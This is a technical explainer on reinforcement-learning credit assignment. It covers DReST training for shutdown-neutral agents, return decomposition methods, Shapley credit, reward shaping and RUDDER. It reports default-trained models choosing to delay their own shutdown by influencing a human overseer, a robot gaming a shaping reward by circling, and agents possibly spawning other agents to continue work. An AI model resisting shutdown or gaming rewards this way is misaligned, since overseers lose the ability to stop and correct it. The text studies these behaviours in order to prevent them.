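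Some learners also train a critic, a network that predicts the reward-to-go from what the agent currently observes. A critic can't predict DReST rewards exactly, because the observation doesn't include the earlier choices. After ten long runs, a perfect long run is worth 0.59 and a perfect short one 1.69. After ten short runs, these values are swapped, even though the agent observes the same starting position. Thornley and colleagues expected the critic's estimates to change with the rewards and to push the policy toward randomness as the rewards do.

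### Results in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a table in place of a neural network and no critic. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents that received each coin's value as reward. In the main gridworld, neutrality averaged 0.99 for the DReST agents and 0.20 for the default agents. Usefulness was 0.90 for the DReST agents and 0.94 for the default agents, and both groups learned to collect coins about equally quickly. In a further test, they left out the division by m and varied how much more reward one trajectory length gave than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length gave ten times as much reward, so the agents chose the less common length at least 11% of the time.

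Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved to neural networks and tested the agents on gridworlds they had not seen in training. They expanded 34 small gridworlds into 976 by reflecting, rotating and shifting them, and used separate designs for the test gridworlds. They trained agents for 100 million steps with PPO and with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a simpler method that also uses a critic. Meta-episodes had 32 mini-episodes, λ was 0.9, and each result is an average over five training runs.

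| Agent | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, test | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The critics worked fairly well, though not perfectly. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to odds of about 79 to 21 in every gridworld, noticeably less even than the table-based agents' odds in a single gridworld. It's hard to know how much of the difference is due to the critic, since the agents also had to generalize. Cullen and colleagues' PPO agents relied partly on the critic's estimates of later states, while their A2C agents used the rewards they received as far as possible and needed the critic mainly as a baseline. Both had nearly the same neutrality, which hints that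 the critic's estimates were not the main cause.

The variety of training gridworlds made a larger difference. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on only the 34 original gridworlds had a test neutrality of 0.52 and a test usefulness of 0.51. With all 976 gridworlds, these scores rose to 0.81 and 0.74.

Surprisingly, DReST agents collected a larger fraction of the available coins in new gridworlds than the default agents did. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting, so they memorised less of the training gridworlds. This is plausible, since the default agents' usefulness fell much further between training and test. PPO's settings differed slightly between the two rewards, and Cullen and colleagues searched more widely for the DReST ones, but A2C used the same settings for both and showed an even larger gain. The usefulness measure also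 favors DReST somewhat, because both are based on the fraction of coins collected out of those available at the chosen length, while the default reward depends on the total collected.

Both studies show that a multiplier can train agents to pursue a goal that spans many runs, and that agents can still learn from the local rewards after they are multiplied. Because both compare DReST with ordinary coin rewards, they don't show whether dividing the mini-episode's score among the coins works better than giving the same score at the end or splitting it evenly.

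### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues first fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds. The model chose from a list of options, such as pressing the button and taking the higher-value coin. Each meta-episode repeated one prompt 32 times, with λ lowered to 0.8 to speed up training. They trained the model with a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer with the average of the other three in its group. On 1,000 new prompts, the trained model picked the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never picked a worse option. A model trained on the default reward picked the best long run every time.

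They then offered both models a chance to delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Taking it raised the expected number of coins overall but lowered the number for a run of either length. The default model took the chance on 91 of 100 prompts and the DReST model on 47. That is a large drop, but a model that training had only taught to pick at random between two options would take the chance about as often as the DReST model did.

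A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* from June 2026 addresses this with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set has 2,048 prompts about everyday tasks. In one, the model is writing a policy memo. It can score 7 or 6 if it keeps the default shutdown time, or 10 or 8 if it requests more time. The model should choose randomly between the 7 and the 10. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the lower-scoring option for either length.

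The harder test used another 500 prompts in which the model could only change the odds of an early or late shutdown, and doing so made its work worse. In one, shutdown has a 60% chance of coming early, and the model's speech will score 4 if it does and 9 if shutdown comes late. The model can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but its speech will then score 3 or 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, even though the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. A model that is neutral about timing should refuse to make this trade.

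| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.620 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.297 | 0.006 |
| Llama, before training | 0.418 | 0.530 |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.227 | 0.000 |

Both trained models ended up well below 0.5, so they hadn't just become more random. Qwen also behaved as intended in three control tests. It favored influencing shutdown when that improved the work at either length, was close to indifferent when doing so had no downside, and leaned against it when it was worse in every way. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown improved the work, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid that kind of option regardless of its benefits or drawbacks. This experiment also compares the trained models with the same models before any fine-tuning, whereas the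 earlier experiment had a default model trained on the same prompts.

These experiments test the multiplier but not the split. The model makes one choice and gets one reward, so there are no separate steps to divide the score among.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the reward makes agents worse at their jobs, and that the loss can grow without limit. If the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 100 in a long run, an agent that always presses the button gets the long run and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral and useful agent averages 51. If the long run's best coin is worth 1,000 instead, the neutral agent still presses the button only half the time, because dividing by m makes both runs worth 1. Its usefulness score also stays at 1, because that score doesn't compare runs of different lengths.

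Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you'd be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible length but ignores its influence on the length.

The objection correctly describes what the reward does. In these gridworlds, the loss can grow without limit in absolute terms, but not as a share of the reward available. An agent that chooses a long run half the time, and collects everything it can, still averages at least half of what it could have had. This guarantee no longer holds when the environment sets the odds. If an early shutdown has a 99% chance and the agent won't give up anything to change that, it gets the larger reward only 1% of the time, however large that reward is.

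Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, but they don't want an agent that always chooses the longer run, because that is the preference they are trying to remove. They cite earlier theoretical work by Thornley arguing that a neutral agent can still be useful because it acts as if the odds of each run length were fixed and does its best given those odds. They have yet to test this. A designer could reduce the loss of usefulness by dropping the division by m, so that a large enough difference in coins would change the agent's choice, but the agent would then become less neutral when it had the most to gain from avoiding shutdown. Thorstad doubts that the loss is justified at all, because the usual arguments that agents will resist shutdown in catastrophic situations rest on assumptions that still need support.

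The multiplier also depends only on the length of the agent's own run. In a reply to a reader of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its authors concedes that the approach does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents to carry on its work, if doing so looks worthwhile regardless of how long it expects to run. The author expects that exact copies would also be neutral, and that attempts to create other agents would be easy to notice, since a neutral agent wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide them.

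## Estimating each step's contribution from many scored trajectories

If a trajectory's score is the sum of hidden step rewards, a learner can find those rewards by comparing trajectories that contain different steps. Café prices can be worked out from bill totals in the same way. If coffee and cake cost 7 together and coffee alone costs 3, the cake costs 4. Splitting the first bill evenly would price each item at 3.5, and splitting it proportionally would require already having some prices.

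Many goals are roughly additive. Ren and colleagues give the examples of the distance a robot runs, the time it takes to navigate somewhere and the number of products made in a given period. The standard method for such goals is least squares. It looks for a reward function r̂(s, a), usually a neural network, that minimises

L = E[ ( F(τ) − Σ_t r̂(s_t, a_t) )² ]

where the average is over stored trajectories. The agent then trains on r̂ in place of the score. As it collects new trajectories, the fit continues, so the rewards improve along with the policy. This split is causal, because r̂ depends only on the current state and action, but it is sum-preserving only where the fit is exact.

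Least squares can need far fewer trajectories than equal credit. In the earlier ten-step task, equal credit needed about 36 trajectories before the gap at one step reached two standard errors, because the other nine steps added noise. Least squares estimates all the steps together, so eleven sufficiently different trajectories are enough to work out all ten gaps exactly. It can also separate actions that tend to occur together. If a driving agent usually honks before it brakes, equal credit rewards honking almost as much as braking, but least squares can separate their effects if some trajectories include one without the other.

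### Why many answers fit

Each trajectory supplies only one equation, however many steps it has. A thousand robot episodes, each a thousand steps long, give a thousand scores for a million steps. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a flexible network can match all the scores in countless ways. For example, it could learn to recognise the last step of each episode and assign the whole score to it. This would fit the scores perfectly, but the reward would still be delayed until the end. Ren and colleagues therefore call the problem ill-posed.

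More data doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Suppose the agent in the two-room problem could see which rooms it had visited. The score would then be additive, since the reward for a visit could depend on whether the room was new. But r̂ could give any reward x for starting in A and still get the totals right, by giving 3 − x for staying there and 5 − x for going on to B. Setting x to 3 gives the natural answer, setting it to 0 puts the whole score at the end, and setting it to 1,000 makes the second rewards −997 and −995. All of these choices have the same best policy when γ is 1, because the totals are the same, but some are much harder to learn from.

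### Guarantees for additive scores

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, work out how much an agent can lose when it sees its states and actions but only the total reward for each episode. They assume a finite number of states, S, and actions, A, and episodes of T steps. Each step has a random reward between 0 and 1 whose average depends only on the state and action.

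For each episode, the algorithm counts how often every state-action pair occurred. If D is the table of these counts, with one row per episode, and F is the list of scores, the estimated rewards are

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀF

This is the least-squares solution with a small addition, λI, which pulls rewards that the data don't determine toward zero.

The agent also has to choose what to try next. An optimistic agent picks the policy with the highest estimated score plus a bonus for uncertainty about that score, but finding that policy is computationally hard in general. Thompson sampling instead adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the data are less informative, and then plans as if the noisy rewards were correct, which is an ordinary Markov decision problem. If the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, Efroni and colleagues add a bonus for rarely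 tried state-action pairs.

They measure performance by regret, which is the total expected score lost over N episodes compared with always following the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that SA is at least T, they prove these bounds:

| Does the agent know how states change? | Exploration | Regret is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Optimism | SA · T · √N |
| Yes | Thompson sampling | (SA)^1.5 · T · √N |
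| No | Thompson sampling and a bonus | S² · A^1.5 · T^1.5 · √N |

Because regret grows with √N, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. An agent that sees every reward can achieve regret of about √(SA) · T · √N. With 100 states and 4 actions, the optimistic bound is 20 times larger, so guaranteeing the same average loss takes 400 times as many episodes. Both are upper bounds on regret, and Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is unavoidable.

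These guarantees hold even though the individual rewards are ambiguous, because the agent only needs to estimate the total for each policy, and different values of x in the two rooms give the same totals. The guarantees do depend on deliberate exploration. Efroni and colleagues note that a plain policy gradient, which can use the total directly, may need exponentially many episodes in T when good trajectories are hard to find.

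### Pass or fail labels

A pass or fail mark is not a sum of step rewards, but its probability may depend on one. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · φ(τ)

Here φ(τ) is a vector of d trajectory features supplied by the designer, and w is a vector of unknown weights. φ(τ) has length at most 1, and w has length at most B, where the learner knows B. The learner estimates w by logistic regression on past trajectories and their marks, then explores optimistically.

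The regret again grows with √N. The multiplier is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the episode length and d, but it can grow exponentially with B. When B is large, some trajectories can pass almost always or fail almost always, so their marks provide little information about how good they were.

This guarantee doesn't require φ to be a sum over steps, so a designer who knew that visiting both rooms mattered could make that a feature. But finding the optimistic policy may take too much computation with such features. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for features that add up over steps, if the agent can explore every direction in the feature space. The algorithm runs a purely exploratory policy in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3), which raises the regret to about N^(2/3). After a million episodes, N^(2/3) is 10,000, while √N is 1,000.

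Even with additive features, the best policy may depend on the history. Suppose an agent's features add up to z = −4 before its last choice, which is between a safe action that adds nothing and a gamble that adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. The agent should gamble, because gambling passes 13.5% of the time and playing safe only 1.8%. If z is +4 instead, it should play safe, which passes 98.2% of the time, compared with 86.5% for gambling.

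Recovering w exactly would therefore not be enough for a Markov learner. If the learner received each step's contribution to z as a reward, it would value both actions at zero on average, so it would have no reason to gamble when behind or play safe when ahead.

### Predicting the score from a sample of steps

Practical methods use neural networks and have no such guarantees, so they need another way to choose among the many solutions. Ren and colleagues found one while trying to reduce computation. Evaluating r̂ at all thousand steps of an episode for every update is expensive, so their method, randomized return decomposition, picks K steps at random and scales up their sum:

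predicted score = (T/K) × (sum of r̂ over the K sampled steps)

It then minimises the squared difference between this prediction and F.

Sampling makes the prediction noisy, and the noise changes which rewards fit best. Call the prediction X. For any random X, the average of (F − X)² is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Every step is equally likely to be in the sample, so the mean of X is the full sum of r̂, and the first part is the ordinary least-squares loss. The second part comes from the standard formula for sampling without replacement. For one trajectory, the loss is therefore

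(F − Σ_t r̂_t)² + T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within that trajectory.

Suppose a three-step trajectory scores 9 and r̂ gives its steps 1, 2 and 6. These rewards add up to the correct total, but with K = 1 the predictions are 3, 6 and 18, and the average squared error is 42. With K = 2 the predictions are 4.5, 10.5 and 12, and the error falls to 10.5. With K = 3 the error is zero. Rewards of 3, 3 and 3 would have no error for any K, so the network moves away from equal rewards only as far as it must to fit the scores of other trajectories.

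When K equals T, the penalty disappears and the method is plain least squares. When K is 1, the network has to predict the whole score from a single step. If all episodes have the same length and the network is flexible enough, its best fit gives each state-action pair the average of F/T over the trajectories that contain it. This is equal credit, and it matches IRCR's guidance reward up to a constant factor. Values of K in between give a compromise between least squares and equal credit.

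Ren and colleagues used K = 64 for robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps. This reduces the penalty's weight to about 1.5% of its value at K = 1, but the factor of T² keeps it substantial. If the step rewards in a full-length episode have a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty equals the penalty for misjudging the score by 12. They also built a version that subtracts an estimate of the penalty, but it usually learned more slowly.

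The penalty also determines the value of x in the two rooms with a visible history. If staying in A and going on to B are equally common, a slight penalty selects x = 2. Starting in A then earns 2, followed by 1 for staying or 3 for going on to B. These rewards are as close to equal within each trajectory as the scores allow. The drawback is that the penalty also spreads credit across steps when a single step decided the outcome.

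### Least squares in two rooms

The agent in the original problem can't see where it has been, so r̂ has only two values, a for choosing A and b for choosing B. Under random play, least squares minimises

(2a − 3)² + 2(a + b − 5)² + (2b − 2)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 3a + b = 8 and a + 3b = 7, so a = 2.125 and b = 1.625. (With K = 1, the values are 2 and 1.75, the same as for the even split.)

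The fitted rewards predict 4.25 for AA, 3.75 for one visit to each room and 3.25 for BB. The true scores are 3, 5 and 2, so every prediction is off by 1.25 and the best trajectories are ranked second. A learner that maximises r̂ always chooses A and scores 3. More data won't change this, because no pair of fixed values can represent a second visit to the same room being worth nothing.

If past play chose A with probability p, then a − b is 3 − 5p, which is half the slope of the expected score. A learner that changed p gradually would therefore settle at p = 0.6, as it would with the even split.

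### Rewards for parts of a trajectory

Plain least squares requires the score to be a sum of separate step rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement with a method called Diaster, which trains a function to assign a reward to any stretch of a trajectory. The function's reward for the whole trajectory should equal the trajectory's score, and so should the sum of its rewards for the two pieces, wherever the trajectory is cut.

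This turns one score into as many equations as there are cutting points. R can also depend on the order of events within a stretch, so a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, can represent it. The reward for a step is the amount by which it increases R for the trajectory so far:

R(first t + 1 steps) − R(first t steps)

These differences add up to R for the whole trajectory, which matches F if the fit is good. But they depend on the history, which a Markov learner can't use. Diaster therefore trains a second function, which takes only the current state and action, to predict the average difference over the histories that lead to them.

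In the two-room example, averaging removes the benefit. The only possible cut is between the two visits, so R for a single visit has to satisfy the same equations as before, which give 2.125 for A and 1.625 for B. R can match the scores of whole trajectories exactly, so a second visit to A earns 3 − 2.125 = 0.875 after A and 5 − 1.625 = 3.375 after B. These rewards reflect the value of switching rooms, but they average to 2.125, and the rewards for a second visit to B average to 1.625. The learner therefore gets exactly the rewards that plain least squares would have given it.

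### Correlated step rewards

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, criticize least squares for treating step rewards as independent when similar steps should earn similar rewards. They model the hidden rewards as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. With their main kernel, the rewards of similar state-action pairs are highly correlated, and the method learns from the data how quickly this correlation fades with distance.

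The method needs a target for each step, so it takes the score and subtracts the current estimates for all the other steps:

target for step i = F − Σ_{t ≠ i} r̂(s_t, a_t)

It then adjusts r̂ and the kernel to make these targets as likely as possible. Plain least squares is the special case with no correlation between steps and no observation noise.

Each trajectory's targets provide only one error, because the gap between a step's target and its current estimate is F minus the sum of all the estimates, which is the same for every step. Xiao and Yu describe their method as pooling the errors of related steps, but the kernel only changes how the method divides the correction for that one error among the steps.

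Suppose two of three steps are almost identical, the third is different, and the noise is small. Plain least squares corrects all three by the same amount. Changing the estimate for one of the similar steps also changes the other, so least squares in effect corrects that kind of step twice. The Gaussian process gives each similar step half a correction and the third step a full one. This could matter for a robot that spends hundreds of steps in nearly the same position.

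The case for the kernel rests partly on the correlation between each reward and the one before it. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025), an earlier version of the idea without the kernel, reports a correlation of 0.92 for a hopping robot but only 0.01 for a reaching arm. High correlations don't refute plain least squares, though. A robot's state changes little from one step to the next, so any smooth reward function will produce correlated rewards, and a neural network tends to give similar states similar values anyway. The kernel also makes the computation for each trajectory grow with the cube of its length.

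In the two rooms, the kernel changes the fitted values but not the gap between them. After random play, A's fitted value is still half a point higher than B's.

### Replacing actions and measuring the change

These methods all infer a step's contribution from trajectories that happened to differ. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, instead rerun a trajectory with some of its actions replaced by a baseline policy's choices, and measure how the score changes. The effect of replacing one action may depend on which others they have already replaced, so they average the effect over every possible order of replacement. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members.

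In the two rooms, the trajectory A, B scores 5, and the baseline chooses each action by coin toss. Randomizing only the first action gives AB or BB, which average 3.5, so the score drops by 1.5. If the second action is already random, the average is 4, and randomizing the first as well lowers it by 0.25, to 3.75. The first action's credit is the average of the two drops, 0.875. The same calculation gives the second action 0.375. The two credits add up to 1.25, the difference between the trajectory's score of 5 and the random-play average of 3.75.

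The credits always add up to the score minus the baseline's score. They also filter out some luck, because a rerun reuses the original random outcomes as long as it matches the original trajectory. For example, if a coin toss decides the outcome regardless of the agent's last action, that action gets no credit even when the agent wins.

Credit depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues analyse an agent that picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. All the steps get nearly equal credit against a random baseline, since a mistake at any of them would probably have ruined the attempt. The steps after the door get almost no credit when the baseline already walks toward the goal but ignores walls. During training, the baseline is the agent's current policy, so an action earns credit for improving on what the agent would usually do.

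An exact calculation would need a rerun for each of the 2^T subsets of actions. Li and colleagues sample subsets and use every rerun to update the credits for all T steps. They used one rerun per trajectory in one experiment, which doubled the number of environment steps, and 16 in another, which multiplied it by 17. The estimates become noisy when a long sequence has to be entirely correct, because nearly every rerun fails.

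The step rewards from the three approaches can now be compared, again with random play:

| Rooms visited | Score F | Least squares | Diaster, before averaging | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 2.125, 2.125 | 2.125, 0.875 | −0.375, −0.375 |
| A, B | 5 | 2.125, 1.625 | 2.125, 2.875 | 0.875, 0.375 |
| B, A | 5 | 1.625, 2.125 | 1.625, 3.375 | 0.375, 0.875 |
| B, B | 2 | 1.625, 1.625 | 1.625, 0.375 | −0.875, −0.875 |
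| Average for A | | 2.125 | 2.125 | 0.25 |
| Average for B | | 1.625 | 1.625 | −0.25 |

The Shapley credits describe each trajectory best. They penalise both visits when the agent repeats a room and reward both when it doesn't. But a learner that averages these credits for each action still finds A ahead of B by 0.5, as it does with the other two methods.

### Learned shares of the score

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, return to the proportional split but learn the shares. Their method is for teams, such as players in simulated football, so it divides the score twice, first among the time steps and then among the agents. Agent i receives

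r_{i,t} = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the score) × F

A neural network first learns to predict contributions that add up to the score, much as in least squares. The method then converts the network's predictions into positive shares that sum to one, so no reward can exceed the score in size, and a step with no local reward can still get credit.

The network's input includes the trajectory's outcome as well as each agent's observations and actions. A pass that leads to a goal can therefore get a larger share than the same pass in a failed attack, so the split isn't causal.

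Because the shares are positive, even a blunder gets a positive reward when the trajectory succeeds. If a team scores 10 and a careless pass gets a share of 5%, the player who made it receives a reward of 0.5. A smaller share would shrink that reward but never make it negative. A learner can still discover that the pass was a mistake if better passes from the same position earn more, but it can't tell from the sign of the reward. Least squares can give the pass a negative reward if trajectories that contain it tend to score less.

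When the score is zero, every player gets zero reward at every step, as in any split that assigns shares of F. If a good run of passes ends in a missed shot, the passes and the miss all get the same reward. The learner can still learn something indirectly from the failure, because successful attacks get more than zero, but the rewards don't show where the attack went wrong.

The split also depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when γ is 1, and it shifts least-squares rewards by the same amount at every step if all episodes have the same length. But if each step's reward is a positive share of the score, an episode that scored 3 now scores −2, and every step that earned a reward now gets a penalty. The step with the largest share, which had the largest reward, now gets the largest penalty. Kapoor and colleagues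 nevertheless claim that their split leaves the best policies unchanged.

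## Paying each step for the change in the predicted score

TAR² can't give a careless pass a negative reward if the team goes on to score, because all its shares are positive. A split can if it rewards each step by how much that step changed the expected score. Suppose a football team's expected score is 10 points before the pass and 8 after it. The pass then gets −2. If the team recovers and scores 10, the steps that raised the expected score back to 10 get a total of +2.

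More precisely, let V_t be the average score of trajectories that begin with the same t steps, if the agent follows its current policy from then on. The reward for step t is

r_t = V_t − V_{t−1}, where V_t = E[ F | first t steps ]

After the last step there is nothing left to predict, so V_T = F. When we add up the rewards, every prediction in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves F − V_0. If all episodes start the same way, V_0 is a constant, and adding it to the first reward makes the split sum-preserving. The split is also causal, since V_t depends only on the first t steps. (If the score has an actual running value at every step, a designer can pay the changes in that and skip the prediction.)

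This rule is useful because it assigns reward when the outcome becomes more or less likely, which may be long before the score arrives. In the earlier example, where an agent unlocks a door and then collects ten coins, the proportional split gave the unlocking step no reward. Suppose an agent standing at the door unlocks it 20% of the time and then always collects all ten coins, for a score of 10. The predicted score at the door is 2 and unlocking raises it to 10, so unlocking earns 8. Collecting a coin earns nothing, because the agent was certain to do it, but leaving one behind would earn −1.

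If the predictions are accurate, future rewards always average zero, because a prediction that was expected to rise would already be too low. A learner that sees the full state can therefore judge an action by its immediate reward alone, without passing the final score back through all the steps in between.

### Potential-based shaping

The same cancellation lets designers give an agent hints without changing its goal. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent, which is known as shaping, but this can backfire. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that earned a reward for moving toward a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on every lap without ever reaching the goal.

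Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this to the reward at each step:

γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

With γ at 1, the robot loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding toward it, so a full circle earns nothing. Over an episode that passes through the states s_0 to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

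[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

With discounting, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The agent has no influence over Φ(s_0), so that term can't affect which policy is best. From any later state s, the same sum lowers the value of every available action by Φ(s), which leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

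The remaining term, γ^T Φ(s_T), is a problem because the agent can influence where it ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first, despite its reward of 0, whenever γ is above about 0.1.

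The remedy is to count the potential of an episode's last state as zero, even when a time limit ends the episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ points out that removing the extra reward for the final move is not enough, because the same imbalance could arise one step earlier.

Rewarding each step for the change in the predicted score is a form of potential-based shaping when γ is 1 and the state contains what the prediction needs. We give the trajectory's score, F, as the reward at the end and use the predicted score as the potential, which we set to zero at the terminal state. Each step before the last then earns the change in the prediction, and the last step earns F − V_{T−1}, where V_{T−1} is the last prediction before the end.

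Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with its Q estimates set to the potential. The learner therefore gets a head start if the potential is good, but otherwise has to unlearn it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can still be exponentially slow. That is true of a poor potential, but an accurate prediction almost cancels the final reward, so the remaining difficulty is predicting the score accurately.

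### RUDDER's theorems

RUDDER learns the prediction from finished trajectories. Arjona-Medina and colleagues first work out what an ideal split would look like. They consider processes in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may depend on the whole history. Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both.

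Their first theorem is that a sum-preserving split leaves the best policies unchanged. The split doesn't affect which trajectories a policy produces or the total reward for any of them, so every policy keeps its expected return. This holds however badly the split assigns credit, and it covers the even and proportional splits too. But the theorem only compares policies by their expected return, and it doesn't guarantee that a given learner will find the best one.

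The second theorem concerns the split that makes learning easiest. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a split optimal if, after any state and action, the later rewards add up to zero on average. They compare this to a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The repair cost is known at once, but the delivery cost comes later. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost to each repair bill, they can ignore later costs and decide from the average bill.

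Let q(s, a) be the expected final score after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The theorem says that a split is optimal for that policy exactly when the average reward at each step is

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

In one direction, the only original reward comes at the end, so the expected next value of q equals its current value, and the expected future differences are zero. In the other direction, if the expected reward from later steps is zero, the rewards so far must already add up to the expected score, q(s_t, a_t). Subtracting the same equation for the previous step shows that the current step's reward is the change in q.

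We can break this reward into two parts by writing v(s) for the average of q over the actions the policy might take in s:

[v(s_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] + [q(s_t, a_t) − v(s_t)]

The first part is luck in where the environment put the agent after its previous action. The second part is how much better the new action is than the policy's usual choice. On average, luck affects all the actions in a state equally, so the action with the highest average immediate reward also has the highest q. This is the third theorem, and it reduces estimating action values to taking averages.

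The reward has to depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, no reward based only on the current state and action can be optimal in this sense. The ideal split also depends on the policy, so it has to change as the agent improves. They expect the combined procedure to converge under standard assumptions, but possibly to a stable point that isn't optimal.

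All of this assumes no discounting, and episodes that either have a fixed maximum length or end in a state that gives no further reward. It also assumes, as before, that the states record what earlier actions contributed to the score.

### Training the predictor

RUDDER predicts the final score with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that can store information from early in a sequence and use it much later. The LSTM processes a finished trajectory step by step and learns to predict the final score after each step. The change in its prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. Training is ordinary supervised learning because the final score of every finished trajectory is known.

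An LSTM suits this method better than a network that makes each prediction from scratch. Suppose the true expected score stays at 10 for two steps. Such a network might predict 9 and then 12, which gives the second step a false reward of 3. An LSTM carries its memory forward, and its prediction tends to change only when it stores something new. If it wrongly predicts 12 at the first step, it will probably predict about 12 at the second, and the errors cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

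RUDDER also keeps a buffer of episodes with previously unseen delayed rewards, and replays those with the largest prediction errors more often. Without this, when there are thousands of ordinary failures, the network could train on a rare success too few times to learn what caused it.

No predictor is perfect, so the changes usually don't add up to the score. RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward after the last step. If the step rewards add up to 4.6 and the score is 5, the correction is 0.4. This keeps the split sum-preserving even when the network's predictions are badly wrong. If the network always predicted 0, the correction would be the whole score, which is the same as giving all the reward at the end. But the correction is itself a delayed reward, and it brings back some of the randomness that the prediction had averaged out.

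A second correction moves rewards earlier when they still come too late. The learner can estimate how much reward is still to come after each step. If a reward of 5 at step 30 is already predictable at step 10, RUDDER can add 5 at step 10 and subtract 5 at step 30, which leaves the total unchanged.

A subtler problem is that the last state determines the score, so a network can learn to predict the score from that state alone. If a robot's inventory shows a key from the moment the robot picks it up, the network can rely on the inventory at the end. Its prediction may then not change when the robot picks up the key, in which case that action gets no credit.

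To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the differences between consecutive steps. The key then appears in the input only once, as a change, so the network has to detect it at that step and store it. They assume that the differences are statistically independent, so that later ones don't reveal earlier ones. In their Atari experiments, the network received the current video frame as well as the difference between two frames, so its input still revealed some information about earlier changes.

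### Predictions in two rooms

In the two-room problem under random play, the prediction starts at 3.75. It moves to 4 if the agent first visits A, or 3.5 if it first visits B, and it ends at the actual score.

| Rooms visited | Prediction | Reward for first visit | Reward for second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3.75 → 4 → 3 | +0.25 | −1 |
| A, B | 3.75 → 4 → 5 | +0.25 | +1 |
| B, A | 3.75 → 3.5 → 5 | −0.25 | +1.5 |
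| B, B | 3.75 → 3.5 → 2 | −0.25 | −1.5 |

These rewards add up to the score minus 3.75. The second visit gets a positive reward whenever the agent switches rooms and a negative one whenever it stays, so an agent that could see where it had been would learn to switch.

The agent in our problem can't see that. Choosing A on the first visit earns +0.25. Choosing A on the second visit earns −1 or +1.5, depending on the first visit, which also averages +0.25. Choosing B averages −0.25 on both visits. A learner that always takes the action with the higher average therefore chooses A twice and scores 3, even though every prediction was exactly right.

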